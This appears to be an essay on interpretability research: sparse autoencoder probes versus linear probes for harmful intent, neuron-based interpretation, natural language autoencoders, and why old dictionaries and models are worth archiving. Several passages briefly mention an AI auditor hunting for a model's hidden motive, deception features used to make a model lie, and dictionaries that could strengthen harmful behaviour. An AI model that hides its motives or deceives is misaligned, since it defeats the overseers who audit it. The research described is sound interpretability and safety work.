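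Smith and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of one or a few features. They expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar examples, because with only a few features it should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes on Gemma Scope's reconstructions also did worse than probes on the real activations, by 0.048 on the unfamiliar examples, so the dictionary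 was missing some of the necessary information.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do badly. Or the dictionary may have missed or distorted the relevant concepts, a problem that better training could fix. They did not think this result alone justified a change of direction, but other groups had found similar weaknesses. For example, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent advantage for SAE probes over simple baselines.

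The team therefore gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that by December 2025 the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to AI safety. But Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 that same month, hoping other researchers would find it useful. The release applied two lessons from the earlier project. The team made the chat dictionaries by further training base-model dictionaries, as it had recommended, and added a training penalty for features that are active on too many tokens.

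Anthropic has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team used to focus on breaking models into understandable components, and now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a dictionary can reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas a linear probe only finds what someone has already labelled. In an early version of the DeepMind project, for example, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests was active on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws before the final comparison, so the linear probe that outperformed the dictionary had also benefited from it. The dictionary's advantage may be small, since Kantamneni and colleagues found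 such flaws with simpler methods too. Other researchers have disputed a separate negative result, reporting that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering.

The DeepMind result is strong evidence against using a public dictionary to detect a known concept when labelled examples are available. It is less informative about exploration, which Smith and colleagues still considered a good use for SAEs.

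### The return to neurons

Anthropic (2023) justified dictionaries by arguing that neurons are not natural units for people to understand. One example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the original InceptionV1 research and is now at Goodfire, has concluded that the field misread the model. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that its last layers were hard to interpret because of faults in its architecture. With an improved architecture and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also argues that many neurons that appear to mix concepts have a meaning that has spread to neighbouring ideas. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

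Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the strongly positive or the strongly negative side of a neuron's activation. The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations they include and what counts as one job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but the two figures are not directly comparable because that project used different tools, an older model and another measure.

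Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and used them to trace circuits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in texts about password cracking and about the Gospels, which seem unrelated, but in both it promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

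If neurons are good enough to replace dictionary features, nobody needs to train or store a dictionary, choose a sparsity level or match features between training runs. Two laboratories with the same model have the same neurons, so a citation needs only the model revision, the layer and the neuron's number. Neurons would still need labels, however. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) presents an atlas of neurons, and its users will need to know how accurate the descriptions are, since the automatic description of the "John" neuron, for example, doesn't mention John.

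In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. But the neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness that SAE features share.

The main objection is the number of neurons a person would have to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) begins with an experiment by Tigges and colleagues on a Qwen3.6 model, which routes each token to a few specialised subnetworks called experts. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in loss within 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 percent in the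 smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

That is an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer for every token across the largest model's 62 layers, while a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder with medium sparsity uses 30 to 60 features. This difference is the best argument for keeping dictionaries, since nobody can read thousands of descriptions per layer to understand one token. But transcoders may use fewer features partly because they omit some of what the neurons compute. In the experiment that Barez and colleagues cite, transcoder reconstructions often changed the model's top prediction. No one seems to have compared neurons and transcoders on a large model at the same loss.

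### Descriptions without a dictionary

A natural language autoencoder would replace both the dictionary and its labels. It consists of two language models, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the average value of this error small:

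L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The description serves the same purpose as an SAE's list of active features. Omitting something important makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions, but the formula doesn't require them to be readable or true. To get readable text, the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised large changes in style during the main training. The finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations, up from 30 to 40 percent after training on the summaries alone.

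In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The team edited the description to mention a mouse instead, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a word other than "rabbit", most often "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something the model used, though imperfectly.

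A verbalizer can describe an activation in any words, whereas a dictionary is limited to the features it has. Verbalizers could therefore avoid the missing concepts and duplicate labels found in public dictionaries. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which an AI auditor tried to find a model's hidden motive without access to the relevant training data. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the paper's method, compared with under 3 percent with other interpretability tools.

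The method's descriptions can also be wrong, which is a serious fault. In the rhyme experiment, one included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the text. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the prompt, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is harder to check. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other means. Running the method on every token of a long transcript would take too much compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. An SAE takes much less compute to run, and anyone with the same files can recompute a feature's strength.

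Natural language autoencoders would not end the need for preservation. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so it can describe the same activation differently the next time. Researchers who quote a description need to save the text, along with the weights and settings that produced it. Anthropic has released trained autoencoders for several open models, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia, so other researchers can already depend on them.

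An alternative to describing a direction is to generate example texts for it. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model. Feng used old SAE dictionaries to test this method, which may replace them. In one test, the texts activated 89 percent of SAE features held back from training.

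Neuronpedia may outlast dictionaries because it has begun to host other tools. One is the J++ lens, which translates a model's activations into words without an SAE (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*).

### What old artifacts are still good for

Researchers still need the evidence behind published claims after a field changes methods. Goodfire also put its February 2026 withdrawal notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, which introduced an earlier interface for Llama 3 8B. Nine months later, Goodfire researchers were promoting neurons. Anyone who now wants to know whether the deception features in the studies of lying and consciousness correspond to particular neurons, or to nothing much, can only find out with the old dictionary.

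In a 2020 paper, researchers reported that a car feature in InceptionV1 spread across several dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, one of those researchers, now says in an essay that no later neuron reads that combination, and recalls never having seen another example. The model is still public, so sceptics can check which account is right instead of having to choose between the paper and the essay.

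Old models are also useful for testing new tools. Neuronpedia still has pages for a dictionary of 24,576 features at one layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. Chen's audit of label scores used stored results for 500 GPT-2 small features, and the flaws it found also affect newer models. If Neuronpedia had deleted those results as outdated, the flaws might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Comparisons over time need at least one thing to stay the same. If a 2024 labelling model scored 0.70 on one dictionary and a 2026 model scored 0.80 on another, the labeller may have improved, or the second dictionary may have clearer features. Running both models on the same dictionary would separate the two explanations. New methods also need to be tested against old controls. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs, probing and even causal analyses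 can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

Investigations of AI incidents are another reason to keep old versions. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team increasingly investigates why its models misbehaved. An outside expert who reviews such a case a year later will need the model and tools the investigators used.

### What biologists learned from standard organisms

Biologists have done much of their work on a few species, such as the fruit fly, the mouse and the roundworm *C. elegans*. When many laboratories study the same animal, they can share mutants and methods, and large projects become worthwhile. Researchers traced how every cell in the adult worm descends from the fertilised egg, and in 1986 others published a wiring diagram of its 302 neurons that neuroscientists still use.

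But a standard organism can be unusual in ways nobody notices. Worms of the main laboratory strain, N2, tend to feed alone, while most wild strains gather in clumps. Researchers traced the difference to one gene and at first assumed that both versions occurred in nature. McGrath and colleagues (2009) showed that N2's version had arisen in the laboratory. Related worms from another laboratory line still carried the older version, so keeping more than one line helped expose the error.

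A standard organism can also be a poor guide to other species. Seok and colleagues (2013) compared how genes respond to burns, injury and inflammation in mice and people, and reported very little similarity. Takao and Miyakawa (2015) analysed the same public data with a different selection of genes and reported a strong similarity. Preserving the data let other researchers see that the disagreement came from the analysis, although it did not settle the argument.

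Cammarata calls InceptionV1 the early field's "model organism", and if the new account is right, it misled researchers much as N2 did. They turned from neurons to dictionaries partly because of the last layers of this one unusual network. Relying on GPT-2 small, or on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, could mislead them again. Measurements by inneratom-ai show how much a result can change within one family of models. Researchers should therefore keep a few contrasting models, perhaps a small old one, a recent large one and a mixture-of-experts model, and repeat important findings on all of them.

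### Where the comparison breaks down

A feature is partly a product of the method that found it, whereas two laboratories that sequence the same worm will get nearly the same result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs recovered 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they explained about 71 percent of the variance. Smith and colleagues doubt that real models have a single set of true concepts.

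If a gene database disappeared, biologists could sequence the organism again and find the same genes, but retraining a lost dictionary would produce a different one. The loss would be permanent, although much of what was lost might have described only one training run. How much that matters depends on the claim. If adding a direction from a dictionary makes a model lie, that remains a fact about the model even if the dictionary is poor. But it may be a fact only about the dictionary that it has six features for deception and no general one. Neurons are more like genes in this respect because they are part of the model, although retraining the model would rearrange them too.

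Old feature labels may also lack the lasting value of old biological knowledge. Flies and humans inherited many genes from a common ancestor, so a discovery in flies often applies to people, whereas a new language model trained from scratch inherits nothing from GPT-2. Similar training text may produce similar concepts, but researchers have to test this each time. Old models are therefore more useful for checking methods than as a source of facts about new ones.

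Files are much easier to preserve than organisms. Fly laboratories have to keep moving their stocks to fresh food, and a strain can change as it breeds, while a file with a known hash stays the same.

### What to keep and what to make again

The table applies these arguments to the parts of a typical artifact.

| Part | Can someone make it again? | Worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dictionary weights | Not the same ones | Yes |
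| Provenance: settings, code version, training text or a description of it | Often not, once people forget | Yes |
| Evidence: prompts, feature strengths and steering results | Only with the exact files and settings | Yes |
| Activations saved for training | Yes, with the model and text | Usually not |
| Labels | Yes, but with different wording | Disputed |
| Example passages | Yes, if the text is still available | Disputed |
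| Web pages and plots | Yes, from the data | Usually not |

The costs mostly support this division. At four bytes each, Gemma Scope 2's parameters take up about 4 terabytes, the same as Neuronpedia's public data, so storing them would also cost around $80 a month. Keeping Gemma Scope 2's 110 petabytes of stored data would cost about $2.2 million a month.

Remaking a dictionary costs far more than storing it. Training the original Gemma Scope took over 20 percent as much computation as training GPT-3, or roughly 6 × 10²² operations. One chip running 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 175,000 hours to repeat that, which would cost $210,000 to $350,000 at $1.20 to $2 an hour, before storage and staff. Even if AI agents removed all the staff costs, keeping the weights would still be cheaper.

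Labels are harder to decide about. Many are wrong, and newer models write better ones, but the old labels determined which features earlier researchers found, and some teams have trained models on them. Researchers can't use a new set to see what a search for "deception" would have returned in 2025. Fifty million labels of 100 bytes each take up 5 gigabytes, which costs about ten cents a month to store. Correcting them is much more expensive, so a sensible compromise is to save a dated copy, stop maintaining it, and use newer labels for everyday searches.

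Example passages take up more space, and their licences may not allow copying. A maintainer can save document identifiers and hashes instead, as long as someone else keeps the text.

The case for keeping a dictionary's weights has limits. A dictionary is of little use without its model. Outsiders never had the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, and Anthropic no longer offers the model. Some files have no licence that would let another organisation host them, and a dictionary can help people strengthen harmful behaviour as well as study it. An archive that has to choose should give priority to dictionaries that published papers cite and whose training text is private, because nobody outside the company that made them could attempt a replacement.
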